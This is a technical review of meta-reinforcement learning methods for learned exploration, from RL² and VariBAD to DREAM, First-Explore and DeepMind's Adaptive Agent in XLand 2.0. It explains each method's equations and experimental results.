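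The tests suggest that the trained networks act almost optimally in these tasks and store the statistics that the optimal choice depends on, along with some redundant detail. They don't show that a network calculates the value of information before it acts. The optimal agent in the bandit comparison doesn't do this either. Mikulik and colleagues computed the Gittins indices in advance, so the agent only looks up the index for each arm's record and pulls the arm with the higher index. A network would pass the test whether it had stored a similar table in its weights or planned afresh at every pull.

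### Training a network to hold a belief

In RL², the only pressure on the network to keep a useful record comes from reward. Zintgraf and colleagues, in *VariBAD*, train the record directly. Their agent has three parts:

- The *encoder* is a recurrent network that reads the history up to step t, written τ:t. It outputs a probability distribution q(m|τ:t) over a latent variable m, a short list of numbers that stands for the task. The distribution has a mean and a variance for each number, so it can express uncertainty.
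- The *decoder* uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole block. It has to predict later steps as well as earlier ones, which is possible in training because the whole block is on record by then.
- The *policy* chooses an action from the current state and the distribution over m.

At each step t, the encoder and decoder learn to maximise

ELBOₜ = E[log p(τ|m)] − KL(q(m|τ:t) ‖ q(m|τ:t−1)),

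where τ is the whole block and the expectation is over values of m drawn from q(m|τ:t). The name stands for "evidence lower bound", because the quantity never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to the block. The first term is higher when m predicts the block well. The second penalises changes in the belief from one step to the next, so a change is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough. The full objective is

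L = E[J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ],

where J is the return over the block and λ weights prediction against reward. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the policy separately and did not let reward change the encoder. Without the decoder and the prediction objective, the method is essentially RL².

The test environment was a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step it spent on the goal and −0.1 for every other step. As the trained agent methodically searched the cells, the decoder's predicted chance of reward dropped to zero in those it had visited. Once the agent found the goal, the variance of its belief fell almost to zero. From the third attempt on, it did as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. A Bayes-optimal agent reaches that level one attempt earlier.

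The policy network receives an explicit belief and turns it into an action in a single pass, without having to calculate the value of information. Zintgraf and colleagues switch the decoder off after training, so the agent does not use it to predict the results of possible actions.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the simulation test on six kinds of task, with an RL² network and a predictive agent built much like Zintgraf's. In most tasks both earned close to the optimal return, but the predictive agent's memory was closer to the optimal belief state. As in the earlier tests, RL² can behave near-optimally even when its memory matches that belief state less closely.

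In two tasks, only the predictive agent came close to the optimal return. One was a hard version of the Tiger problem, in which one door hides a tiger (−100) and another a treasure (+10). The agent can listen for the tiger, at a reward of −1 each time, but what it hears may be wrong. Suppose the tiger stays where it is and each sound is right 80% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average. If a second sound agrees, the probability that the door is safe rises to 0.94 and the value of opening it to about +3.5, so the agent does better to listen more than once. In the hard version, where RL² did not come close to the optimal return, the sounds were less reliable and the tiger could move, which makes old evidence go out of date.

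The other task was the eleven-armed bandit in which the last arm reveals the best one. The RL² network learned to pull the revealing arm first but did not use the answer consistently. Wang and colleagues' network had solved a very similar bandit, so the failure is not inherent in RL². Kuo and colleagues say their version gives less structured feedback, and they also made the RL² network pass its memory through a narrow layer before choosing. The result is still a useful warning that an agent can give up a chance at reward to get information without making good use of it.

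### When the tasks differ from those in training

A policy that is Bayes-optimal for its training distribution may be far from optimal for other tasks. Two of the prediction tasks in Mikulik and colleagues' study illustrate this. All coin biases were equally likely in one, while in the other most coins favoured tails and the average probability of heads was 1/6.

| Flips so far | Optimal forecast of heads, all biases equally likely | Optimal forecast of heads, most coins favouring tails |
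|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 heads | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 16 heads, 4 tails | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Both forecasters are Bayes-optimal for their own coins. If the second one receives coins from the first one's distribution, its forecasts start out badly wrong and improve as evidence accumulates. But a trained network may not recover even that well. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that when an agent such as theirs is given tasks from outside the training distribution, its encoder will make wrong inferences and its policy will fail to act appropriately on beliefs unlike those in its training.

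The evidence on how badly this affects RL² is mixed. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a Tiger problem with sounds that were right 70% of the time and tested them with sounds that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agent averaged −15.9, close to the optimum, and RL² averaged −25.6. However, RL² had already fallen short during training on this version of the problem, so the gap cannot all be due to the change.

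Hoppmann and Scholz report that RL² soon stopped improving on several benchmarks with simulated robots, even on tasks like those in training. But when a running robot had to reach unfamiliar target speeds, RL² scored around −150 almost from the start, while MAML never got above −400. They could not determine the reason from the published results. Implementation also matters, since later work found that a carefully built recurrent agent can compete with Zintgraf and colleagues' method.

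Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2025), in *RL³*, used the lessons of that work to build a stronger RL², replacing the recurrent network with a transformer, which can look back at any earlier step directly. They compared it with their method, RL³, in which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm runs inside each block and estimates the return from each action in the current task. The network receives these estimates, the number of times it has tried each action, and the history.

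With five-armed bandits, the two methods were almost equal. Over 500 pulls, RL² earned 392.1 and RL³ earned 393.2. When the arms' payoff probabilities came from a different distribution, RL² still scored close to RL³, with 430.2 against 434.9. Both scores rose because the new bandits had better arms.

The differences were larger in Duan and colleagues' random decision processes. For blocks of up to 500 steps, the methods performed about equally well on familiar tasks. In longer blocks, RL³ continued to improve relative to an agent that knows the task, while RL² got worse. An agent should do better by this measure when it has more time to learn, so optimal behavior can't explain the decline. The decline is consistent with the earlier finding that RL² gets harder to train as blocks get longer.

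RL³ also did much better than RL² in grid mazes of 13 × 13 cells. It kept its lead when Bhatia and colleagues added obstacles, slippery tiles or dangerous tiles, or put the goal only in corners. It was already ahead in the original mazes, so coping better with change does not fully explain its lead in the altered ones. When they made movement on most tiles fully predictable, both methods improved, and RL³ gained 80% more points than RL². A shift away from the training tasks can make a problem easier, especially for a method whose estimates become accurate sooner when there is less randomness.

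Bhatia and colleagues argue that the estimates help because they do not depend on the training distribution. With enough varied experience, they approach the true values in any task, whereas a belief over the wrong set of tasks may never become correct. The estimates also don't depend on the order of events, so HTH and THH produce the same estimates. In bandits with payoffs of 0 or 1, the estimates and counts together are a sufficient belief state. A network that received only the estimates and counts, without the history, earned 391.8 over 500 pulls, about the same as RL².

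A compact belief state is sufficient for the set of tasks it was designed for, but the details it discards may matter outside that set. For example, counts of heads and tails are sufficient for an ordinary coin. If the test coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, however, an agent that kept only the counts can't detect the pattern, because only the order of the flips reveals it.

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, make a similar argument for richer memories. Within each attempt, their agent's memory is a small network whose weights keep updating at every step, even after training, while the rest of the agent stays frozen. The agent stores a summary at the end of each attempt and can retrieve relevant summaries in later attempts.

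On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent succeeded more than half the time on kinds of task absent from training, and its advantage over other methods, including RL², was especially large on these. This is good evidence of transfer but weaker evidence about exploration, because the agent could see the goal's coordinates. The agent did have to search in mazes that gave reward only at the goal. Najar and colleagues found that, as attempts went on, it retraced old paths less often and reached new areas, and that it outperformed the transformer agents they compared it with.

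### Changing what counts as optimal

Designers can change an agent's attitude to uncertainty by changing the experience that training provides, because the optimum depends on that experience. A Bayes-optimal agent is *risk-neutral*, meaning it maximizes the average return regardless of how widely returns vary, and *ambiguity-neutral*, meaning it acts as if it knew the odds even when it doesn't. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents without these properties.

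To make an agent sensitive to risk, they altered the chances of its outcomes during training according to its own estimates of their value. If action a normally leads to outcome o with probability T(o|a), and the agent values that outcome at V(o), the altered probability is proportional to

T(o|a) × exp(βV(o)).

A negative β makes bad outcomes more common during training, and a positive β does the opposite. Suppose the agent chooses between an urn that always pays 0 and one that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both pay 0 on average, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. With β = −1, the probability of +1 during training falls from 0.5 to about 0.12 and the second urn's average payoff falls to −0.76, so the agent learns to prefer the urn that always pays 0. For small β, the learned value of an option is roughly its mean payoff plus β times the variance.

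In tests, agents trained with β = −1 chose the certain urn most of the time, and agents trained with higher β chose the risky urn more often. In another experiment, agents had 20 draws and could learn the urns' contents only by drawing from them. All agents with β at or below zero drew from the certain urn first. This was a sensible way to explore, because the urn's marbles were all the same colour, so one draw revealed the reward it would always give.

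To make an agent sensitive to ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained 20 agents on urns of red, green and white marbles. The agents' value estimates were similar for familiar urns but varied when an urn contained a new colour. The researchers then trained another agent whose only inputs were the average and spread of these 20 estimates. Its training also included blue marbles, which the first 20 agents had not been trained on. The researchers tested it with yellow marbles, which were new to all the agents.

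The agent tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles if blue marbles had lost it a point in training, and to choose those urns if blue marbles had earned it points. Similarly, in a grid world, agents that had good experiences with blue marbles collected more of the unfamiliar grey marbles.

In one version of the experiment, the agent chose urns with yellow marbles because in training, disagreement among the 20 agents had been a sign of reward. This preference can look like curiosity, but the agent made only a single choice, so nothing it learned about yellow marbles could help it later.

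## What learned exploration depends on, and how training for it fails

Training on reward alone can teach an agent to explore almost optimally in small tasks, but it often falls short in larger ones. One reason is that exploring helps only if what the agent finds out is still useful later, the agent remembers it, and training credits the action that obtained it. Another is that early in training, before the agent can use information, reward can teach it to stop looking for any.

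### Recurrence, memory and credit

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied these conditions one at a time. They adapted Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to estimate the value of each possible next action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so it does not deliberately choose at random.

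They trained the network with the Deep Q-Network (DQN) algorithm. For each step in the training data, DQN moves the estimate Q(h, a) for history h and action a towards

r + γ max Q(h′, a′),

where r is the reward that followed, h′ is the history with this step added, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. An action that reveals something useful can therefore get credit for the later choices it improves. Between attempts, γ was 0.9 in the main experiments. Setting it to 0 removes all credit for later attempts.

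The objective had no exploration bonus, but the training data came entirely from random actions. The outer loop therefore still explored, and only the exploration within blocks had to come from reward.

One task was a three-armed bandit that gave a reward of 1 or 0, with one pull per attempt. The other was a gridworld with holes to avoid, where reaching the goal after t steps gave a reward of 1/t. After each attempt the task changed with probability 1/n, so each block of attempts on the same task lasted n attempts on average. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches an oracle given the task. The context is the recent history available to the model, measured in tokens, the small units that make up its input.

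| Condition | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting: mean block length 30, 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Mean block length 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Mean block length 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Mean block length 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of context | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit for later attempts | little change | 0.408 |

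With a mean block length of 1, every pull is in a new bandit, so no strategy can do better than chance. With 32 tokens of context, the network has almost no record to work from. These results confirm that an agent needs recurring tasks and memory to improve within a block, but they don't isolate exploration. An agent that never gave up reward for information, and only used what it happened to find, would fail in the same conditions. Thompson sampling's score also fell from 0.614 to −0.066 as blocks got shorter, although its exploration rule stayed the same.

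Removing credit for later attempts is a better test, because the agent can still remember and use what it finds. In the gridworld, this lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, well outside the margins of error. The agent still had a reason to search for the goal, since finding it earned reward in the same attempt. The drop is probably due to the loss of exploration that helps only later, such as looking for a shorter route.

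Even with full credit, the gridworld agent explored unevenly. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring. Its worst failures came from repeatedly walking into walls.

### Exploration without credit for later pulls

In the bandit task, the agent kept exploring even when training gave it no credit for later pulls, and its score hardly changed. Rentschler and Roberts had not expected this. With γ at 0 between attempts, the network learns to predict only the next reward, so choosing the highest prediction should be pure exploitation.

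Rentschler and Roberts propose that the network does something close to Thompson sampling, which they call *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. A transformer's estimates can vary with irrelevant details of a long context. If the estimates vary more for arms whose payoffs are more uncertain, then choosing the arm with the highest estimate resembles choosing the best arm in a randomly drawn task.

The evidence comes from running the agent many times on the same bandit, each time with different random experience already in its context. At first the agent chose different arms in different runs, but as it gained experience of the bandit, its choices became more alike across runs.

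A simpler explanation also fits this result. If every payoff probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, an untried arm has an expected reward of 0.5 and an arm that has failed once has an expected reward of 0.33. An agent that cares only about the next reward will therefore leave an arm that fails and try a new one. Before the first pull, all three arms are equally good, so the choice depends on tiny errors in the agent's estimates, which vary by context. Once the arms' records differ, these errors matter less and the choices converge.

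The agent's high score isn't conclusive either. It scored 0.704 to Thompson sampling's 0.614, but a purely greedy rule also beat Thompson sampling in Duan and colleagues' bandits with ten pulls.

Thompson sampling and fixed noise in an agent's estimates can both make its choices vary across runs, so a better test would check whether the variation depends on the agent's uncertainty. Suppose one arm is known to pay 60% of the time, while a second has paid on half of its pulls. Thompson sampling chooses the second arm about 35% of the time if its record is one win in two pulls, but only about 2% of the time if its record is 50 wins in 100. An agent with fixed noise in its estimates would choose the second arm equally often in both cases.

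The starting context also complicates the result, because Rentschler and Roberts filled it with experience from random actions before every test, whereas an RL² agent begins each block with a blank memory. The variation they measured came from differences between these contexts, so an agent with an empty context might make the same first choice every time. The random experience probably came from other bandits, because a context full of pulls of the same three arms would have revealed the best arm at the start.

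Even if the account is right, it explains only some kinds of exploration. Thompson sampling never pulls the revealing arm in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, and a network learns to use that arm only if training credits the pull with rewards from later pulls. Rentschler and Roberts say they have not established the mechanism theoretically and it may not extend to more complex tasks.

### The chicken-and-egg problem

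Random training data continue to include examples of what follows from every kind of action. An RL² network instead learns from its own actions, and it takes an action less and less often if that action seems to lower its return.

This creates a chicken-and-egg problem, as Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call it in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. Exploring raises the return only if the agent can use what it finds, but the agent can learn to use information only if it has explored. Their post for the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a robot chef. If the robot can't cook, it gets no reward for finding the ingredients, because it still fails to make a meal. But it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

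The two-armed bandit with ten pulls shows the problem in numbers. Arm A gives 0.5 and arm B gives 0.3 on average, so an untrained network that picks arms at random earns 0.4 per pull. Its expected total is

- 0.3 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.9 if it happens to pull B first, and
- 0.5 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.1 if it happens to pull A first.

Early training therefore makes a first pull of B less likely, even though trying B and then keeping the better arm would earn 6.15.

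Training favours pulling B only once the network makes enough use of the result. The first pull of B gives up 0.2 in immediate reward and provides information worth up to 1.35, so the network must capture at least 15% of that value before exploring increases total reward. Until then, training makes pulls of B rarer, which leaves the network fewer examples from which to learn to use the results. In the bandit with the revealing arm, the immediate loss is 0.85 and the information is worth up to 14.4, so the network has to capture only 6%. This may partly explain why reward alone was enough there.

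Liu and colleagues analyse a case where one action in an unrewarded first attempt reveals which action will earn a reward of 1 in the next. Their learner, which stores its value estimates in a table, at first gives the revealing action a low value because it has not yet learned how to use what the action reveals. After that, it takes the action only when the ε-greedy rule selects it at random. With eight actions and ε = 0.1, this happens about once in 80 blocks. The learner can eventually break this pattern, but only after many samples.

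### Novelty bonuses during training

One remedy is to keep a single policy and reward it for trying unfamiliar things while it trains. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called HyperX. They built it on VariBAD, which gives the policy an explicit belief b about the task. The training reward becomes

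r + λ₁ ‖f(s, b) − g(s, b)‖² + λ₂e.

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is the visible state, and g is a network with fixed random weights. Another network, f, learns to reproduce the output of g for the combinations of state and belief that the agent has already met, so the difference between their outputs is large only for new combinations. A familiar state counts as new if the agent returns to it with a different belief. The term e is VariBAD's error in predicting the latest state and reward, which draws the agent to states where its beliefs are still poor. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so the finished policy should maximise only the ordinary reward.

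In one test, the agent had to find a treasure hidden in tall grass. It could search the grass or climb a mountain, which carried an extra penalty but let it see where the treasure was. RL² and VariBAD learned only to search the grass. In all ten training runs, HyperX learned to climb the mountain and then go straight to the treasure. Partway through training, though, the HyperX agent climbed the mountain and stayed at the top, because the bonus for prediction errors was high there.

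Another test used a simulated running robot that had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. The robot received informative rewards only after moving far enough from its starting point. HyperX averaged 819.6, while RL², VariBAD and four other methods scored around zero.

Zintgraf and colleagues also gave an agent the exact belief, so it did not have to learn inference. It scored −3.0 without a bonus and 824 with the bonus for new combinations of state and belief, so poor inference did not cause the failure without a bonus. A bonus for new states alone gave a score of 639. Agents trained with that bonus ran far enough to discover the right direction, but if they had gone the wrong way, they returned to the unrewarded area and stayed there.

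HyperX keeps the original goal of maximising reward over the whole block, but it is more complex than training on that reward alone. It needs an explicit belief, and its designers have to choose how large the bonuses are and how quickly they fade. The finished policy may still seek novelty if the bonuses last too long, and the chicken-and-egg problem returns if they fade before the network can use what it finds.

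### Separate training for exploring and exploiting

Liu and colleagues remove the circular dependency between learning to explore and learning to exploit by training each on a different objective. Their method, DREAM, gives each training task an identification number, μ, and trains an exploitation policy that can use it. The policy can then learn to cook in kitchen 12, for example, before any policy has learned to search that kitchen.

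The policy does not receive μ directly. An encoder turns μ into a short description z, and together they learn to maximise

E[V(z; μ)] − λ I(z; μ),

where V is the return and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much z reveals about μ. The second term makes the encoder discard whatever the policy doesn't need. In a kitchen, it should keep the location of the ingredients and drop the colour of the walls.

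A separate exploration policy learns to recover z by acting. Its reward at each step is

log q(z|τ:t+1) − log q(z|τ:t) − c,

where τ:t is the history up to step t, q is a decoder's estimate of how likely z is given that history, and c is a small cost per step. The policy earns more when a step makes the correct description more probable. It gets no reward for cooking, so poor cooking can't discourage it from searching. With an unfamiliar task, the agent explores for one attempt, the decoder produces z from what it observed, and the exploitation policy uses that z in later attempts.

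Liu and colleagues prove that the best solution to these separate objectives also gives the best possible return in the later attempts, provided the networks are flexible enough and the exploration attempt is long enough to reveal everything relevant. They also prove that in simple cases DREAM needs fewer samples than RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of an attempt.

One test of DREAM used a 3D environment where a sign behind a barrier showed whether the agent should fetch red or blue objects. The correct object gave +1 and the wrong one −1. DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign, and its returns were close to optimal. The end-to-end methods, including a version of RL², never read the sign and learned to avoid all the objects. An agent using Thompson sampling wouldn't read the sign either, because it acts as though it already knows the right colour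 and goes straight to an object.

DREAM sets aside one attempt for exploring and ignores the reward in it. This is reasonable if the robot has a setup period in which reward doesn't matter, but it can be wasteful if reward counts in every attempt. In the two-armed bandit with only two pulls, an agent that has to use its first pull to gather information would try B, although the best policy never does.

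DREAM also needs the identification numbers during training. Norman and Clune (2024), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, point out that an arbitrary number gives no information about a task that training has not already covered. The encoder must learn about each number separately, which becomes difficult if every training task is new. Having to do so also limits the benefit of a curriculum that moves from easy tasks to harder ones, like the one used to train DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

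Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, does without these numbers. It trains two policies that share most of one network:

1. The explore policy runs an attempt and adds it to the shared memory.
2. The exploit policy uses that memory to run an attempt of its own, aiming for the highest return in that attempt alone.
3. Training makes the exploit policy's actions more likely if its return equalled or beat the best so far in the block.
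4. Training makes the explore policy's actions more likely if the exploit attempt that followed beat the best so far.

After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploratory attempts and keep the number k that gives the highest total reward. On a new task, the agent explores for k attempts and exploits for the rest.

Training still reinforces exploration only when it leads to better exploitation, so the two policies still depend on each other. But the explore policy is no longer penalized when its own attempt earns little reward. The exploit policy can start learning from random exploration, and the explore policy can then learn to explore in ways that improve exploitation.

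Norman and Clune tested First-Explore on tasks where exploring lowers immediate reward. One was a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. Arm 1 always gave a reward of 0.5, while the average rewards of the other arms varied around 0. Four of the five RL² networks learned to pull only arm 1. In the "treasure rooms" task, the agent moved through a dark grid and received positive or negative rewards from hidden objects. In the ray maze, it could see three goals but couldn't tell which were traps.

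| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, arm 1 pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, arm 1 pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2, ten attempts | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2, six attempts | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray maze, four attempts | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

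The strongest evidence for the chicken-and-egg problem is that RL²'s total reward more than doubled when arm 1's reward was changed from 0.5 to 0, even though no arm's reward increased. The comparison between methods is less clear. First-Explore also did better in the versions where exploring didn't reduce immediate reward, so its transformer or its training rule may account for some of its advantage.

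The treasure rooms also show that the reward lost by exploring is only part of the difficulty. Objects are worth between −4 and 2, so a first visit to an object earns −1 on average. One object in three is positive, with an average value of 1, so returning to an object only if it is positive earns an average of a third of a point per attempt. Exploring in the first of ten attempts therefore raises total reward only if the agent makes good use of more than three of the nine remaining attempts. Norman and Clune also tried milder traps, with which the agent needed to make good use of only more than one later attempt. RL² still earned only 0.4, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore. Remembering an object's location and finding the way back may be much harder to learn than pulling the same arm again.

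HyperX scored poorly here but succeeded on the mountain, where climbing was also penalized. Norman and Clune argue that its bonuses help when reward is sparse but can't overcome reward that discourages exploring. They trained HyperX for ten times as long in the treasure rooms and got the same result. As the bonus faded, the agent learned to stay still. HyperX may have succeeded on the mountain because the penalty for climbing was only slightly higher than the ordinary penalty for each step.

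A First-Explore agent cannot decide when to stop exploring. In the ray maze, each goal has a 30% chance of giving +1 and otherwise gives −1, so a first visit earns −0.4 on average. An agent that explores once and exploits three times can average at most −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. The optimal agent explores a second time only if the first goal was a trap, and can average 0.64. First-Explore's 0.47 is close to the 0.5 limit for exploring once.

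The explore policy also doesn't plan a series of explorations, because training rewards it only for improving the next exploit attempt. For example, an agent might have four days to search a plain, starting from the centre each morning. It could spiral outwards on the first day without covering any ground twice, but it would have to cross that ground again on later days. It would do better to search one quarter each day. Norman and Clune also warn that the explore policy has no reason to avoid harmful actions, since it ignores negative rewards in its own attempts.

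### Memory for long searches

When an agent needs hundreds of steps to find any reward, it can forget where it has already looked and waste later attempts searching there again. Najar and colleagues designed METTA for such cases, giving it a memory network that learns continually and stored summaries of earlier attempts. METTA trains end to end on reward, with no separate exploration policy or novelty bonus.

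Najar and colleagues tested it in mazes that gave a reward only at the goal, with ten attempts of up to 500 steps. They compared it with two transformer agents, ECET and TrMRL, after the same amount of training:

| Method | Share of maze visited | Overlap between successive attempts | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |

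An overlap of 1 means the agent visited exactly the same cells in successive attempts. Repeating cells this way is a poor strategy if the agent hasn't found the goal, but a good one if it already knows the best route. The overlap figures are therefore informative only when considered with METTA's higher success rate and shorter attempts.

Najar and colleagues also found that performance on new mazes dropped sharply when they stopped the memory network from learning during an attempt. When they removed the summaries of earlier attempts, test success stayed near zero for about the first 500,000 training steps, while versions with summaries began to improve much sooner. On robot tasks, learning during an attempt made little difference when the agent could see the goal, but it helped in a pushing task with a hidden goal, even in the first attempt, when the agent had no summaries to use.

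These mazes don't test whether METTA would give up reward to explore, because the agent loses no immediate reward by searching. Better memory makes information easier to use, which should make exploration easier to learn, but METTA has no specific protection against the chicken-and-egg problem.

METTA's memory update is more complex than an ordinary RL² network's, since part of its network has to take a learning step each time the agent acts. This makes it slower than the transformer agents with short histories, but with histories of 500 steps it took 2.2 milliseconds per step, compared with 9.2 for TrMRL. Najar and colleagues designed METTA for tasks that stay fixed throughout a block and leave tasks that change midway to future work.

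## How DeepMind's Adaptive Agent was trained in XLand 2.0

Most of the agents described so far explored bandits, grids and small mazes, and many did badly when blocks were long or exploring was costly. In January 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which learns within a block in 3D worlds with unfamiliar rules. AdA builds on the basic method of RL², adding a vast supply of tasks, a transformer memory, automatic selection of training tasks, and a smaller teacher network. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* varies these ingredients one at a time, which gives some idea of how each contributes to exploration.

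### A world whose rules change

XLand is a simulator that generates 3D worlds containing walls, cubes, spheres and pyramids in three colours. The agent sees through a first-person camera and can move around and carry objects. Its goal is a *predicate*, a statement about the world that is either true or false. For example, near(black cube, yellow sphere) is true when the two objects are at most a metre apart. Other predicates concern whether two objects touch, a player is holding something, or one thing has a clear line of sight to another. The agent gets a reward on every frame in which the goal predicate is true, so it earns more by reaching the goal sooner.

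DeepMind researchers built the first version, XLand 1.0, in 2021 to train agents that do well on a new task at the first attempt. XLand 2.0 adds *production rules*. Each rule has a condition (a predicate) and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects involved in it vanish and the new ones appear. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. Even an agent with long experience of XLand has to find out what combining two objects does in the current task. The team estimates that the system allows at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

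The task generator first draws a goal, then works backwards to add a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects it needs. It also adds up to ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up a necessary object and produce only distractors. Triggering a dead end can make the goal unreachable until the next attempt, so combining objects indiscriminately is a poor strategy.

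The agent receives a description of the goal and the rules, but the generator hides part of the rules in one of three ways:

- It can hide a whole rule, so that the agent learns only that a rule exists.
- It can hide an object by replacing it with a numbered placeholder in every rule.
- It can hide the predicate in a condition, so that the agent knows which objects matter but not whether they should touch, be near each other, or do something else.

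If all the rules were visible, the agent could in principle read them and plan. Hiding them forces it to experiment.

One of the team's hand-written test tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, is an example. The agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. There are two rules, both completely hidden from the agent. One creates the cube, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. The agent can see only part of the world at a time, and the terrain has drops that it can't climb back up.

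In a simplified version of the task, there are two possible pairs of objects, each equally likely to be the right one, and the agent can try only one pair per attempt. It succeeds on the first attempt half the time. Either outcome reveals which pair is right, so the agent can succeed on every later attempt, because a reset puts everything back in the same place and changes only the direction the agent faces. Over six attempts it averages 5.5 successes, compared with 3 if it keeps choosing at random. In this version, the agent never has to give up reward for information, since both pairs are equally likely to succeed on the first attempt. It does have to remember the outcome and, after a failure, infer that the other pair is right.

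### What the agent observes and learns from

A training block consists of one to six attempts. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 agent steps, depending on the task.

At each step, the network receives a colour image of 72 × 96 pixels, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, the agent's last action and reward, and some information about the agent's hand. It also receives the time left in the attempt and the number of attempts remaining, which is given exactly up to five and as "more than five" above that. The agent needs this information to explore well because, as in the two-armed bandit, exploring may not be worthwhile near the end of a block.

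AdA's training counted the rewards from every attempt but discounted later rewards. The team acknowledges that this may have discouraged AdA from giving up reward early in a block to earn more later.

The learning algorithm, Muesli, trains a policy together with a small predictive model. From the current memory, the model predicts rewards, future returns and the agent's own action probabilities up to four steps ahead. The algorithm then moves the policy towards a target of the form

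π_target(a|h) ∝ π(a|h) × exp(clip(A(h, a))),

where h is the history and A is the *advantage*, the estimated return from action a minus the average return from that history. Muesli normalises the advantages and clips extreme values to keep the changes moderate. If two actions are equally likely and have advantages of 1 and −1 after this step, the target gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

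The predictions may help the agent learn to explore. To predict the reward for combining two objects under a hidden rule, the network has to remember what happened when the agent combined them before. Training on these predictions therefore encourages the network to store the results of experiments even before the policy can use them, as in VariBAD. The team did not compare Muesli with an algorithm that makes no such predictions, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

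AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores the results of its computations at earlier steps and can access them directly. Each of its six layers stores results from 300 steps. Because these results contain information about even earlier steps, the memory can in theory reach back 1,800 steps, the length of six 300-step attempts.

The main single-player version of AdA has 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in its transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps. This took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including the teacher's training, and AdA was still improving at the end.

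### Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn much from, so the team tried two ways of selecting better ones.

In *no-op filtering*, the agent and a policy that does nothing each make ten separate attempts at a proposed task. The filter accepts the task if the agent's scores vary, differ enough from the idle policy's scores, and are not too high.

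*Prioritised level replay* (PLR) keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks and trains the agent only on those. It regularly evaluates new tasks and swaps them in if they have a higher fitness score than the worst task in the archive. Ideally, fitness would measure *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own, but calculating regret requires knowing the best policy for each task. AdA's training uses the average size of the agent's prediction error instead,

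|rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ|,

where V is the agent's estimate of future return. It counts only the errors from the last attempt in a block.

The simplified version of Wrong Pair Disappears shows why the error should be measured on the last attempt. Suppose a success is worth 1. Before the first choice, even a perfect agent can predict only 0.5, so its error is 0.5 whichever pair it tries. On the last attempt, an agent that remembers the right pair correctly predicts 1 and has no error, while an agent that has forgotten it still has an error of 0.5. A high error on the last attempt can therefore identify tasks in which the agent has not yet learned to use what it could have found out on earlier attempts.

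Both methods did much better than drawing tasks uniformly, and PLR did better than no-op filtering, especially when the agent had many attempts. One likely reason is that no-op filtering tests the agent on single attempts and so can't detect whether a task rewards learning from one attempt to the next. Under both methods, the selected tasks started simple and became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method is designed to increase complexity. This probably eases the chicken-and-egg problem, because the agent often succeeds by chance in simple tasks and can learn to repeat a success before it faces tasks that require a long search.

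Prediction error is still an imperfect measure of regret. An agent that always fails and expects to fail has an error of 0, however much it has left to learn. The team also points out that errors tend to grow as the agent earns more reward. Similarly, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that in simulated robot navigation, two other scores that PLR often uses didn't reliably identify tasks the agent could solve only some of the time. PLR trained the agent much of the time on tasks it had already mastered.

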